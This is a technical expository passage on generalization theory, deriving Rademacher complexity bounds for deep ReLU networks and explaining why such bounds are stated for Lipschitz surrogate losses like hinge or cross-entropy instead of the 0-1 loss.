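# Rademacher complexity bounds for norm-constrained deep ReLU networks and the case for minimizing surrogate losses

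## Classifiers, losses and the gap between training and test error

A generalization bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. One standard way to prove such a bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random signs. For deep networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the resulting bounds depend on how large the network's weights are. They limit the error rate by using a surrogate loss, a substitute such as cross-entropy that a training algorithm can minimize more easily.

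Modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, yet they can fit those examples completely and still predict well on new ones, as Lei and Xie (2026) describe in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. Under the classical theory, they should memorize the examples and fail on everything else. Bounds based on the size of the weights, rather than their number, are one attempt to explain this mismatch. The explanation is only partial so far, because the bounds are far too large to be informative for most trained networks.

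### Scores, margins and errors

We start with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = -1. The training set consists of n examples (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_n, y_n), drawn independently from a fixed distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. New examples come from the same distribution. The distribution can be unknown, but the guarantees no longer apply if the test data come from a different one.

A binary classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) and predicts its sign. For a label y of +1 or -1, the margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the score is also far from zero. With K classes, f outputs one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest score. The margin is then the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the three scores for an image are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.6, the classifier predicts the first class. The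 margin is 0.4 if the first class is correct and -0.4 if the third is.

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right (a tie counts as wrong here). Its expected value on a new example is the risk R(f), which for this loss is simply the error rate. Its average on the training examples is the empirical risk:

R_n(f) = (1/n) × (number of training examples that f gets wrong).

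Both definitions carry over to any other loss. The generalization gap is R(f) - R_n(f), which is difficult to determine because we can observe only R_n(f).

The 0-1 loss does not depend on the size of the margin, so margins of 0.001 and 1,000 both give a loss of 0.

### Deep ReLU networks and the size of their matrices

The ReLU is the function σ(z) = max{0, z}, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A deep ReLU network alternates it with multiplication by matrices:

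f(x) = W_D σ(W_{D-1} σ( ... σ(W_1 x) ... )),

where σ acts on each entry of a vector separately. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, work with networks of this form. The number of matrices D is the depth, and the width h is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them. The network has no bias terms, that is, no constants added before σ. This costs less than it may seem to, because a constant 1 appended to every input does the job of a bias in the first layer.

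For example, a network with D = 2 might have a first matrix W_1 with rows (1, -1) and (0, 2) and a second matrix W_2 = (2, -0.5). For the input (3, 1), the first layer gives (2, 2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and the score is 4 - 1 = 3. For the input (1, 3), the first layer gives (-2, 6), which the ReLU turns into (0, 6), and the score is -3.

Doubling both matrices changes the scores to 12 and -12 but leaves the predictions the same. This happens because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every α ≥ 0, so multiplying any one layer by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Doubling all the matrices of a D-layer network therefore multiplies every score by 2^D without changing any predicted class. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing another by 10 gives exactly the same function.

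The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm are two common measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, the Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the spectral norm is 4. The gap can be much larger. The h-by-h identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 because it leaves every vector unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is √h because it has h entries equal to 1. At a width of 1,024, that is 32. For any h-by-h matrix, the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm and at most √h times as large.

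The spectral norms of a network's matrices also limit how fast its output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. It is 3 for the function 3z, 1 for the ReLU, and the spectral norm of W for the map from x to Wx. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of its functions, so that of a ReLU network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its matrices. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) start from this product to define their measure of complexity in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*.

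The product of the layers' norms is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the two-layer example, the spectral norms are about 2.29 and 2.06, with a product of 4.72, and the product of the Frobenius norms is 5.05. The true Lipschitz constant is √13, or about 3.61, because the network is linear with slope vector (2, -3) wherever both hidden units are active and flatter everywhere else. Both products overestimate the constant even with two layers and six weights, because multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

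### Why training error flatters the chosen function

Suppose somebody fixes a function f before looking at any data. Its losses on the n training examples are then independent values of 0 or 1 with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far their average can stray:

P( R(f) - R_n(f) > ε ) ≤ e^(-2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.05, Zhu (2019), in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, calculates this bound as 0.39 for 10 examples, 0.12 for 100, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000.

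A learning algorithm picks a function that does well on the training examples, so its choice depends on all n of them. As Sutherland (2025) points out in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, the losses of the chosen function on these examples are then no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

The training error of the selected function also underestimates its risk on average. Let f* be the function with the lowest risk in the class, and let the algorithm pick the function f̂ with the lowest training error. Then R_n(f̂) ≤ R_n(f*) on every training set. In expectation, the training error of f̂ is therefore at most R(f*), which is at most R(f̂) by the definition of f*. Picking from a larger class tends to make the underestimate worse.

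If 1,000 classifiers label inputs by tossing coins, and the true labels are coin tosses too, every classifier has an error rate of exactly 1/2. With ten training examples, a given classifier gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. The chance that the best of them makes at most one mistake is above 99.99%. Its training error is then at most 0.1, and adding the allowance of 0.39 would put its error rate at 0.49 or less, when it is actually 0.5. So the inequality fails for the best classifier more than 99.99% of the time, although it was supposed to fail in only 5% of cases.

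The usual solution is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every function in the class at once. If every function's gap is at most ε, then so is the gap of the function the algorithm chooses, however it chooses it.

For a class of N functions the proof takes two lines. Each function has its own set of "bad" training sets, those on which its gap exceeds ε, and by Hoeffding's inequality a random training set falls into that set with probability at most e^(-2nε²). The probability of landing in at least one of N bad sets is at most the sum of the N probabilities (the union bound), hence at most N·e^(-2nε²). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 - δ, every f in the class satisfies

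R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For the thousand coin-tossers and ten examples, the allowance rises from 0.39 to 0.70, which is valid but too large to be useful. Zhu gives another example, which treats each of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States as a classifier that "predicts" the winner of a presidential election. The training examples are the results of 56 elections. Suppose a search finds one county with a perfect record. With 95% confidence, its error rate on future elections is at most 0.31. This bound is high for a perfect record, but reasonable given how many counties were searched.

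The allowance depends on the class size N only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, going from one function to a million raises it from 0.012 to 0.029. The bound also applies to neural networks, since a computer stores each network in finitely many bits and the class is therefore finite, but it requires an impractical number of examples. Sutherland works this out for a network that takes up 100 megabytes, which is small by present standards. There are 2^800,000,000 such networks, and the logarithm of that number is about 554 million. The bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of just 50%, that the network with the lowest training error comes within 0.2 of the best error rate in the class. Much of this requirement arises because the union bound counts networks separately even when they make nearly the same predictions, as two networks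 do when they differ by 0.00001 in a single weight.

### From the number of weights to their size

Counting the label patterns that classifiers can produce on the data is less wasteful than counting the classifiers themselves. On n inputs, two-class classifiers can produce at most 2^n patterns, however many classifiers there are. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern on that set, and its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size v of the largest set it can shatter. Classifiers that cut the number line at one point and may call either side positive can shatter two points but produce only six of the eight patterns on three points, so v = 2. Linear classifiers with an offset in d dimensions have v = d + 1.

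Once n exceeds v, the number of patterns is at most (en/v)^v, a polynomial in n. The logarithm of this count can then replace ln N in the bound on the gap, and the leading term becomes roughly √(v ln n / n). This term is small when n is much larger than v.

For neural networks, v tends to grow with the number of weights. (This isn't true of all models. Zhu mentions a one-parameter family of sine waves with infinite VC dimension.) Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, found that for networks of threshold units, an error rate of ε requires about as many examples as the number of weights divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks with p parameters and D layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension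 lies between constant multiples of pD·log(p/D) and pD·log p. It therefore grows with depth as well as with p, and p alone already exceeds n in most modern applications.

At that point the bound is empty, and sharper constants would not rescue it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, show why with a two-layer ReLU network that has 2n + d weights and can fit any labels whatever on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The construction is short:

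1. Project the inputs onto a direction along which they all have different values, and sort them by that value.
2. Give the network n hidden units with first-layer biases chosen so that the first unit switches on just before the first input, the second between the first and second inputs, and so on.
3. Write the hidden units' outputs on the n inputs as a matrix. It is triangular with positive numbers on the diagonal, so it has an inverse, and some choice of output weights produces any n target values exactly.

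If the labels are again coin tosses, every classifier has a test error of 1/2, but this class always contains one with a training error of 0. A VC bound must hold for every distribution, including this one, so its bound on the gap for this class must be at least 1/2. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky call any analysis of this kind "doomed" because it cannot distinguish such a class from the collection of all possible functions.

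Practical networks behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A small version of the Inception architecture reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and about 86% to 89% test accuracy, depending on the training settings. With random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. The number of parameters was the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference in test accuracy.

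A solution had been available for twenty years. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than ...*, Peter Bartlett (1996) considered networks with any number of sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth, bounded function of their input. He assumed that the magnitudes of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. His theorem bounds the error rate by the share of training examples with a margin below some chosen γ > 0, plus a complexity term.

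That term depends on the fat-shattering dimension, which is based on shattering at a scale γ. A set of inputs is shattered at scale γ if each input can be assigned a reference level so that, for every way of labeling the inputs "above" or "below", some function in the class is on the labeled side of every level by at least γ. Functions with small weights cannot vary that much independently on many inputs. For two-layer networks with input coordinates between -1 and 1, Bartlett's bound on this dimension is of order A⁶·log(d)/γ⁴, up to further logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, even though the VC dimension of the same class is infinite.

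The dependence on A is steep and gets steeper with depth. For D layers the exponent of A is D(D + 1), which is 30 for five layers. Still, the result made a guarantee possible for networks with more weights than examples, and it gave some support to weight decay, the practice of penalizing large weights during training.

The theorem depends on pairing A with γ. A limit on the weights alone would not restrict a ReLU network's predictions, because halving every matrix leaves them all unchanged. But halving the matrices also shrinks the margins by a factor of 2^D, so fewer training examples clear a fixed γ. As Zhang and colleagues note, Bartlett's theorem itself does not cover ReLU networks, because it requires units with bounded output and a ReLU's output can grow without limit.

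## How Rademacher complexity bounds the gap

Like the fat-shattering dimension, Rademacher complexity works for real-valued functions, but it leads to simpler proofs and often to tighter bounds. It measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the training inputs. A class that can closely match almost any set of signs can also fit the noise in the training labels, so a low training error is weak evidence of a low test error.

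### Matching random signs

Let F be a class of real-valued functions and x_1, ..., x_n a fixed set of inputs. Toss a fair coin for each input to get signs s_1, ..., s_n, each +1 or -1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on these inputs is

Rad_S(F) = E_s [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) ].

S is the sample, and the expectation E_s is over the signs alone. The sum is large when f tends to be positive where the sign is +1 and negative where it is -1. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, a different f can match each set of signs best. (If no function attains the maximum, the supremum replaces it.) The expected Rademacher complexity Rad_n(F) is the average of Rad_S(F) over random samples of size n.

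A class with a single function has complexity 0, because each random sign is equally likely to be +1 or -1. Suppose instead that the class contains the two constant functions +1 and -1, and there are two inputs. Half the time the two signs agree, and one of the constants matches both, which gives 1. Otherwise both constants give 0, so the complexity is 1/2. On 100 inputs, the complexity of this class falls to about 0.08, because the numbers of +1s and -1s are usually close. A class that produces all four sign patterns on two inputs has complexity 1, because some function in it always matches both signs. The classifiers that cut the number line at one point produce six of the eight patterns on three inputs. For the other two patterns, the best classifier gets two signs right and one wrong, which gives 1/3, so the complexity is (6 × 1 + 2 × 1/3)/8 = 5/6.

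When every f takes only the values +1 and -1, the sum (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) equals 1 minus twice the share of signs that f gets wrong. The complexity is therefore 1 minus twice the average, over random labels, of the lowest training error that the class can reach. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues came close to measuring this quantity. In a two-class version, a network that could fit every random labeling would have the maximum complexity of 1.

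In principle, one could estimate the complexity by training on random labels. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) showed that a single draw of the signs is enough for a good estimate when n is large. But this requires finding the function in the class that best matches the signs, which is computationally hard for some classes (see the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*). In practice, theorists look for upper bounds instead.

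Multiplying every function in a class by 10 multiplies its Rademacher complexity by 10, whereas the VC dimension stays the same. Adding one fixed function to every member doesn't change the complexity, because the random signs make that function's contribution average to zero. Including all weighted averages of the members doesn't change it either, because a weighted average of several sums is never larger than the largest of them. So the infinite class of all weighted averages of finitely many functions is no more complex than the finite class itself.

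Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a class of N functions with values +1 and -1 by √(2 ln N / n). The bound is 0.037 for a thousand classifiers and 10,000 examples. The complexity depends only on the functions' values on the sample, so N can be the number of distinct label patterns they produce there. Substituting the VC bound on that number gives √(2v ln(en/v)/n), which recovers the VC bound on the gap up to constants.

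### The uniform convergence theorem

To bound the gap, we apply the definition to losses. Write z = (x, y) for an example and g(z) for the loss of f on it, and let G be the class of all such functions g as f ranges over F. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 - δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2·Rad_S(G) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where R and R_n are the risk and the empirical risk for this loss. The proof below follows *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. It concerns the largest gap in the class,

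Φ(S) = max over g in G of ( E[g(z)] - (1/n) Σ g(z_i) ),

because a bound on Φ(S) holds for every function at once.

We begin by showing that Φ(S) is rarely far above its expected value. McDiarmid's inequality covers any quantity computed from n independent inputs, provided that replacing one input changes the quantity by at most some constant c. The probability that the quantity exceeds its expectation by t or more is then at most e^(-2t²/(nc²)). For an average of n values between 0 and 1, c is 1/n and the result is Hoeffding's inequality. The same c works for Φ(S), since replacing one example moves every training average by at most 1/n and so moves the largest gap by at most 1/n. Hence, with probability at least 1 - δ/2,

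Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ(S)] + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The square root does not depend on the class at all. The richness of the class matters only through E[Φ(S)].

That expectation still contains the risk, which depends on the unknown distribution. To remove it, imagine a second sample z'_1, ..., z'_n from the same distribution. Its usual name is the ghost sample, because nobody ever collects it. The risk of g is the expected average of g on the ghost sample, so Φ(S) is the maximum over g of an expected difference between two averages. Choosing g after seeing the ghost sample can only make the difference larger, so

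E[Φ(S)] ≤ E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ (g(z'_i) - g(z_i)) ].

Next come the random signs. The examples z_i and z'_i are independent and have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged. But a swap turns the i-th difference into its negative. We can therefore toss a coin for each i, multiply the i-th difference by the resulting sign s_i, and still have the same expectation. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, which lets us separate the ghost sample from the real one. Since -s_i has the same distribution as s_i, each part contributes Rad_n(G), and

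E[Φ(S)] ≤ 2·Rad_n(G).

This argument is called symmetrization. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a more practical interpretation of the signs. If we divide the sample at random into a validation half, with sign +1, and a training half, with sign -1, the largest difference between the average losses on the two halves is (2/n) times the largest value of Σ s_i g(z_i). This also explains the factor of 2.

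The last step is to replace the expected complexity with the empirical one, which depends only on the data. Changing one example changes Rad_S(G) by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. With probability at least 1 - δ/2, Rad_n(G) is at most Rad_S(G) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The bound contains twice the complexity, so this step adds two more copies of the square root, for a total of three. By the union bound, both inequalities hold with probability at least 1 - δ, which proves the theorem.

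For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02. Reducing δ to one in a million raises it only to 0.033. A large bound at this sample size must therefore come from the complexity term.

Without the final replacement, the bound has 2·Rad_n(G) and a single √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) term, which is about 0.006 in the same example. The expected complexity is usually unknown, but an upper bound on the empirical complexity that holds for every possible sample also holds for the average. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that bounds based on weight norms are of this kind.

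The upper bound from symmetrization is also relatively tight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) mentions a reverse argument, "desymmetrization", that gives a closely related lower bound on the largest gap. A large complexity is therefore more than an artifact of the proof, but it does not show that the function a training algorithm picks has a large gap.

In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked a two-sided version of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Much of the work went into proving that the maximum over infinitely many functions has a well-defined expectation, which textbooks tend to assume. They proved this first for countable classes and then for classes whose values depend continuously on a parameter, such as a vector of weights. The loss of a ReLU network meets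 this condition if it is a continuous function of the scores. The 0-1 loss does not meet it because it jumps when a score changes sign.

### From losses to scores

The theorem's bound depends on the complexity of the loss class G, but a limit on the weights restricts the network's scores. For classifiers that output +1 or -1, the 0-1 loss equals (1 - y·f(x))/2, so G has exactly half the complexity of the classifier class F, and the term 2·Rad_S(G) becomes Rad_S(F). This doesn't help with norm limits, because the outputs +1 and -1 don't retain the size of the score.

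The contraction lemma converts between losses and real-valued scores. On a fixed sample the labels are fixed too, so the loss on the i-th example is a function φ_i of the score alone. If every φ_i has a Lipschitz constant of at most ρ, then

Rad_S(G) ≤ ρ·Rad_S(F).

The proof replaces one loss at a time. Fix the signs s_2, ..., s_n and write T(f) for the sum of the other n - 1 terms. Averaging over the two values of s_1 gives

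½ max over f of [ T(f) + φ_1(f(x_1)) ] + ½ max over f' of [ T(f') - φ_1(f'(x_1)) ].

This is half of a single maximum over pairs (f, f'), in which φ_1 appears only in the difference φ_1(f(x_1)) - φ_1(f'(x_1)). That difference is at most ρ|f(x_1) - f'(x_1)|. We can drop the absolute value because swapping f and f' leaves T(f) + T(f') unchanged, so we can always order the pair to make f(x_1) - f'(x_1) nonnegative. Splitting the maximum again gives the original expression with ρ·f(x_1) in place of φ_1(f(x_1)). Repeating this for the other n - 1 examples removes the remaining losses. *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016) credits Meir and Zhang with a simple proof of the lemma and extends their method to functions with several outputs.

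The lemma fails for the 0-1 loss because that loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose that every score is 0.001 or -0.001 and that F contains a function for each pattern of signs on the n inputs. The complexity of F is only 0.001. The 0-1 losses can form any pattern of zeros and ones, so the best match has loss 1 wherever the random sign is +1 and loss 0 elsewhere. The complexity of the losses is therefore 1/2, which is 500 times that of the scores, and smaller scores would make the ratio larger. With a loss whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the complexity of the losses would be at most 0.001. Norm-based guarantees for the error rate therefore use a Lipschitz loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

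An extra factor of 2 appears if complexity is defined with absolute value bars around the sum. The absolute value of u = Σ s_i φ_i(f(x_i)) is max(u, 0) + max(-u, 0), and the two parts have the same expected maximum over F because the signs are symmetric. So the expected maximum of |u| is at most twice that of max(u, 0). If φ_i(0) = 0 for every i, adding the zero function to F turns the maximum of max(u, 0) into an ordinary maximum of u, to which the lemma applies, so the total factor is 2ρ. Maurer notes that the 2 is necessary in this version.

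The same factor of 2 arises inside a neural network, where the sum is a vector and a norm replaces the absolute value. Applying the lemma separately to each of D layers could multiply the bound by 2^D. A more general form of the lemma, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Comparison inequality for Rademacher processes*, helps avoid this. It lets us apply any convex, non-decreasing function to the maximum before taking the expectation.

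With K classes, the loss depends on K scores at once. For a loss with Lipschitz constant ρ with respect to the Euclidean norm of the score vector, Maurer proved that

E[ max over f of Σ s_i φ_i(f(x_i)) ] ≤ √2·ρ·E[ max over f of Σ s_ik f_k(x_i) ],

where the sum on the right runs over all examples i and classes k, and every pair has its own random sign s_ik. Bounding the K scores separately then gives √2·ρ times the sum of their K complexities. This can be wasteful when the scores share most of their weights, as they do in a deep network.

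### Linear predictors

A linear predictor f(x) = w·x is a network with one layer. Let F contain all linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ M, and suppose that every input has norm at most B. For given signs,

Σ s_i (w·x_i) = w·(Σ s_i x_i),

which is largest when w has length M and points in the same direction as Σ s_i x_i. The maximum is M‖Σ s_i x_i‖, so the complexity is exactly (M/n)·E‖Σ s_i x_i‖.

To bound the expected length, square it first. The squared length is the sum of s_i s_j (x_i·x_j) over all pairs i and j. When i and j differ, s_i s_j is +1 as often as -1 and the term averages to zero. Only the terms ‖x_i‖² remain, and their sum is at most nB². Since an expected length is at most the square root of the expected squared length (a case of Jensen's inequality),

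Rad_S(F) ≤ (M/n)·√(Σ‖x_i‖²) ≤ MB/√n.

The sum behaves like a random walk. After n steps of length B, each forward or backward at random, the walker is typically about B√n from the start, rather than nB.

The bound does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. With a million features, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about a million, so the VC bound is useless for 60,000 examples. For M = 10 and B = 1, MB/√n is 0.041 whether there are two features or a million. With a loss between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap is then at most 0.082 + 0.006 = 0.088 with 99% probability. The bound also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that this is useful for kernel methods, which apply linear predictors to transformed inputs.

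No better bound is possible without further assumptions on the inputs. If the inputs are orthogonal and all have norm B, then Σ s_i x_i has length B√n for every choice of signs, so the complexity equals MB/√n.

The bound also depends on the choice of norm. If M limits the sum of the absolute weights and B limits the largest absolute coordinate of any input, the bound becomes MB·√(2 ln(2d)/n), which now depends on the dimension d, but only through a logarithm.

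The theorem requires M to be fixed before seeing the data, but a predictor's norm is known only after training. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David solve this by applying the theorem to the limits 2, 4, 8, …, with a failure probability of δ/(2i²) for the limit 2^i. These probabilities add up to less than δ, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. One can then use the smallest limit above the trained norm. For norms above 1, this at most doubles the complexity term and adds a very slowly growing logarithmic term.

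### Origins and conventions

Vladimir Koltchinskii, Dmitry Panchenko, Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson developed this use of random signs in learning theory around 2000. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii proposed a penalty, computed from the data and random signs, for choosing between models of different complexity. The usual VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on this penalty, so it can be smaller than they are for a particular distribution.

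In *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, Koltchinskii and Panchenko applied the method to margins and improved Bartlett's bound for sigmoid networks. For five layers, their bound on the gap grows like A^5/γ, while his grows like A^15/γ^5, where A is again the limit on the weights into each unit.

Constants from different papers are not directly comparable because papers can define Rademacher complexity differently. Koltchinskii and Panchenko take the absolute value of the sum in the definition. The complexity term in their margin bound is 4ρ·Rad_n(F), with one factor of 2 from symmetrization and another from contraction. Without the absolute value, the term is 2ρ·Rad_n(F).

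Bartlett and Mendelson take the absolute value of the sum and divide it by n/2 instead of n. If F contains -f whenever it contains f, their complexity is exactly twice the one defined here. Otherwise the difference can be larger. For example, on two inputs, the class containing only the constant function +1 has complexity 0 under the definition here and 1 under theirs. With their definition, the symmetrization bound has no factor of 2, and the bound for linear predictors is 2MB/√n. The complexity term in their margin bound is 2ρ times their complexity, which matches the 4ρ of Koltchinskii and Panchenko.

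## Why the guarantee is stated for a surrogate loss

A limit on the weights restricts the size of a network's scores, but the 0-1 loss depends only on their signs, and the contraction lemma does not apply to it because it jumps at zero. For ReLU networks without biases, no other argument can show that small weights imply a small gap between training error and test error.

### Small weights rule out no classifier

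Dividing each of a network's matrices by a large enough number brings the network within any norm limits M_1, ..., M_D, however small, without changing any predicted class. The networks within the limits therefore produce exactly the same classifiers as the networks with no limits, so a bound on the gap for the 0-1 loss that holds for every network within the limits also holds for every network outside them.

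Such a bound is useless for wide networks. The two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues still fits any labels, including coin tosses, after we shrink both of its weight matrices to a Frobenius norm of 0.001. The bound on the gap must therefore be at least 1/2 even under this norm limit.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) points out the same problem and recommends a loss that depends on the scale of the output, such as cross-entropy. Suppose a three-layer network for two classes has a margin of 8 on every training example, and the product of its three norms is 1,000. Halving every matrix reduces the margins to 1 and the product to 125. Halving them again reduces the margins to 0.125 and the product to about 16. The training error stays at 0 as the norms shrink, but the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(-m)) at margin m, divided by ln 2, rises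 from 0.0005 to 0.45 and then to 0.91.

### The training error is hard to minimize

The 0-1 loss is also unsuitable for gradient descent. Unless some training example has a score of exactly zero, a small enough change to the weights changes no prediction. The training error is therefore constant around almost every choice of weights, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent would never leave its starting point.

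Other algorithms do not need gradients, but minimizing the number of classification errors is computationally hard even for half-spaces, which are linear classifiers with an optional offset. If some half-space classifies every training example correctly, we can find one efficiently. If a few examples don't fit, finding the half-space with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves the problem in general unless P = NP.

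*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that it is NP-hard to find a half-space that is right on 51% of the examples, even if some monomial is right on 99%. A monomial is a very simple kind of half-space, such as the rule "feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent". Always giving the more common label already achieves 50%, so an efficient algorithm can do almost no better in the worst case, assuming P ≠ NP. Amaldi and Kann had earlier shown only that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 261/262 of the highest possible number of correct examples. Later papers lowered this factor to 415/418 and then 84/85, before two groups reached the optimal value of just over 1/2.

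These results apply to algorithms that must output a half-space. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that there are no NP-hardness results for algorithms that may output any classifier, such as a deep network. Evidence of hardness for these algorithms depends on stronger assumptions. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) proves that such algorithms cannot efficiently match the best half-space if certain lattice problems, such as approximating the shortest vector, are hard in the worst case.

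The difficulty remains even when the inputs are well behaved. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) considers half-spaces without an offset, which are one-layer networks in the notation used here, with inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. It assumes that Learning With Errors, the cryptographic problem of telling noisy linear equations from random ones, is hard. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the best half-space's, for any c > 0.

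A surrogate loss does not get around these results. Huang and Juba cite a theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues for the same Gaussian setting. If the best half-space has a small error rate ε, minimizing a convex, monotone surrogate cannot guarantee an error rate of smaller order than ε·√(log(1/ε)). When minimization results in this larger error rate, the surrogate loss is at least as high, so the guarantee remains true but becomes weak.

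All of this concerns the worst case, but large networks routinely reach zero training error on real data. For these networks, the zero gradient is the more practical obstacle. The rescaling problem would remain even if a computer could minimize the training error instantly, because a low training error and small weights would still not bound the test error.

### Losses that are never smaller than the 0-1 loss

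The average surrogate loss is an upper bound on the error rate if the loss is at least 1 on every mistake and never negative. A loss φ(m) that depends only on the margin m meets these conditions if it is non-negative, never increases with m and equals 1 at m = 0, because every margin of zero or less then has a loss of at least 1.

The hinge loss max{0, 1 - m} and the exponential loss e^(-m) meet these conditions directly. The logistic loss equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at zero, so it must first be divided by ln 2. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) note in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* that support vector machines minimize the hinge loss, logistic regression the logistic loss and AdaBoost the exponential loss. The ramp loss equals 1 for margins up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin γ and stays at 0 for larger margins.

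The table below gives the Lipschitz constants of these losses with respect to the margin. The last column is for the truncated loss min{1, φ(m)}.

| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz constant | After truncation at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | none | none |
| Ramp | min{1, max{0, 1 - m/γ}} | 1/γ | 1/γ |
| Hinge | max{0, 1 - m} | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | max{0, 1 - m}² | none | 2 |
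| Logistic, divided by ln 2 | ln(1 + e^(-m))/ln 2 | 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 | 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 |
| Exponential | e^(-m) | none | 1 |

The exponential loss gets steeper without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so its Lipschitz constant is finite only after truncation removes the part at negative margins. Before the division by ln 2, the slope of the logistic loss approaches -1 for large negative margins but is only -1/2 at zero, so truncation halves its Lipschitz constant.

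With K classes, cross-entropy plays the same role. The softmax function turns the scores f_1, ..., f_K into probabilities

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + ... + e^(f_K)),

and the cross-entropy loss is -ln p_y, where y is the correct class. It is the logistic loss applied to a network's softmax outputs, as *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) puts it. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^(-m)) exactly. With more classes it lies between ln(1 + e^(-m)) and ln(1 + (K - 1)e^(-m)), because the other K - 1 scores are all at least m below the correct one and the highest of them is exactly m below it.

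If the prediction is wrong, some other class has a score at least as high as the correct class's. The probabilities of these two classes add up to at most 1, so the correct class's probability p_y is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2. The error rate on any set of examples is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by ln 2. For example, if the average on the training set is 0.05, the training error is at most 0.05/0.693, or 7.2%. The error reaches this limit only if every mistake is a tie between two classes and every other example has almost no loss. Confident mistakes have a loss much larger than ln 2, so the actual error rate is usually lower.

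The inequality is uninformative once the average loss reaches ln 2, because the bound on the error rate is then at least 1. For example, a ten-class network that gives every class the same score has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which gives a bound of 3.3.

### The combined guarantee

Let φ be a loss with values between 0 and 1 that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and has a Lipschitz constant of ρ. The guarantee for two classes now takes three steps:

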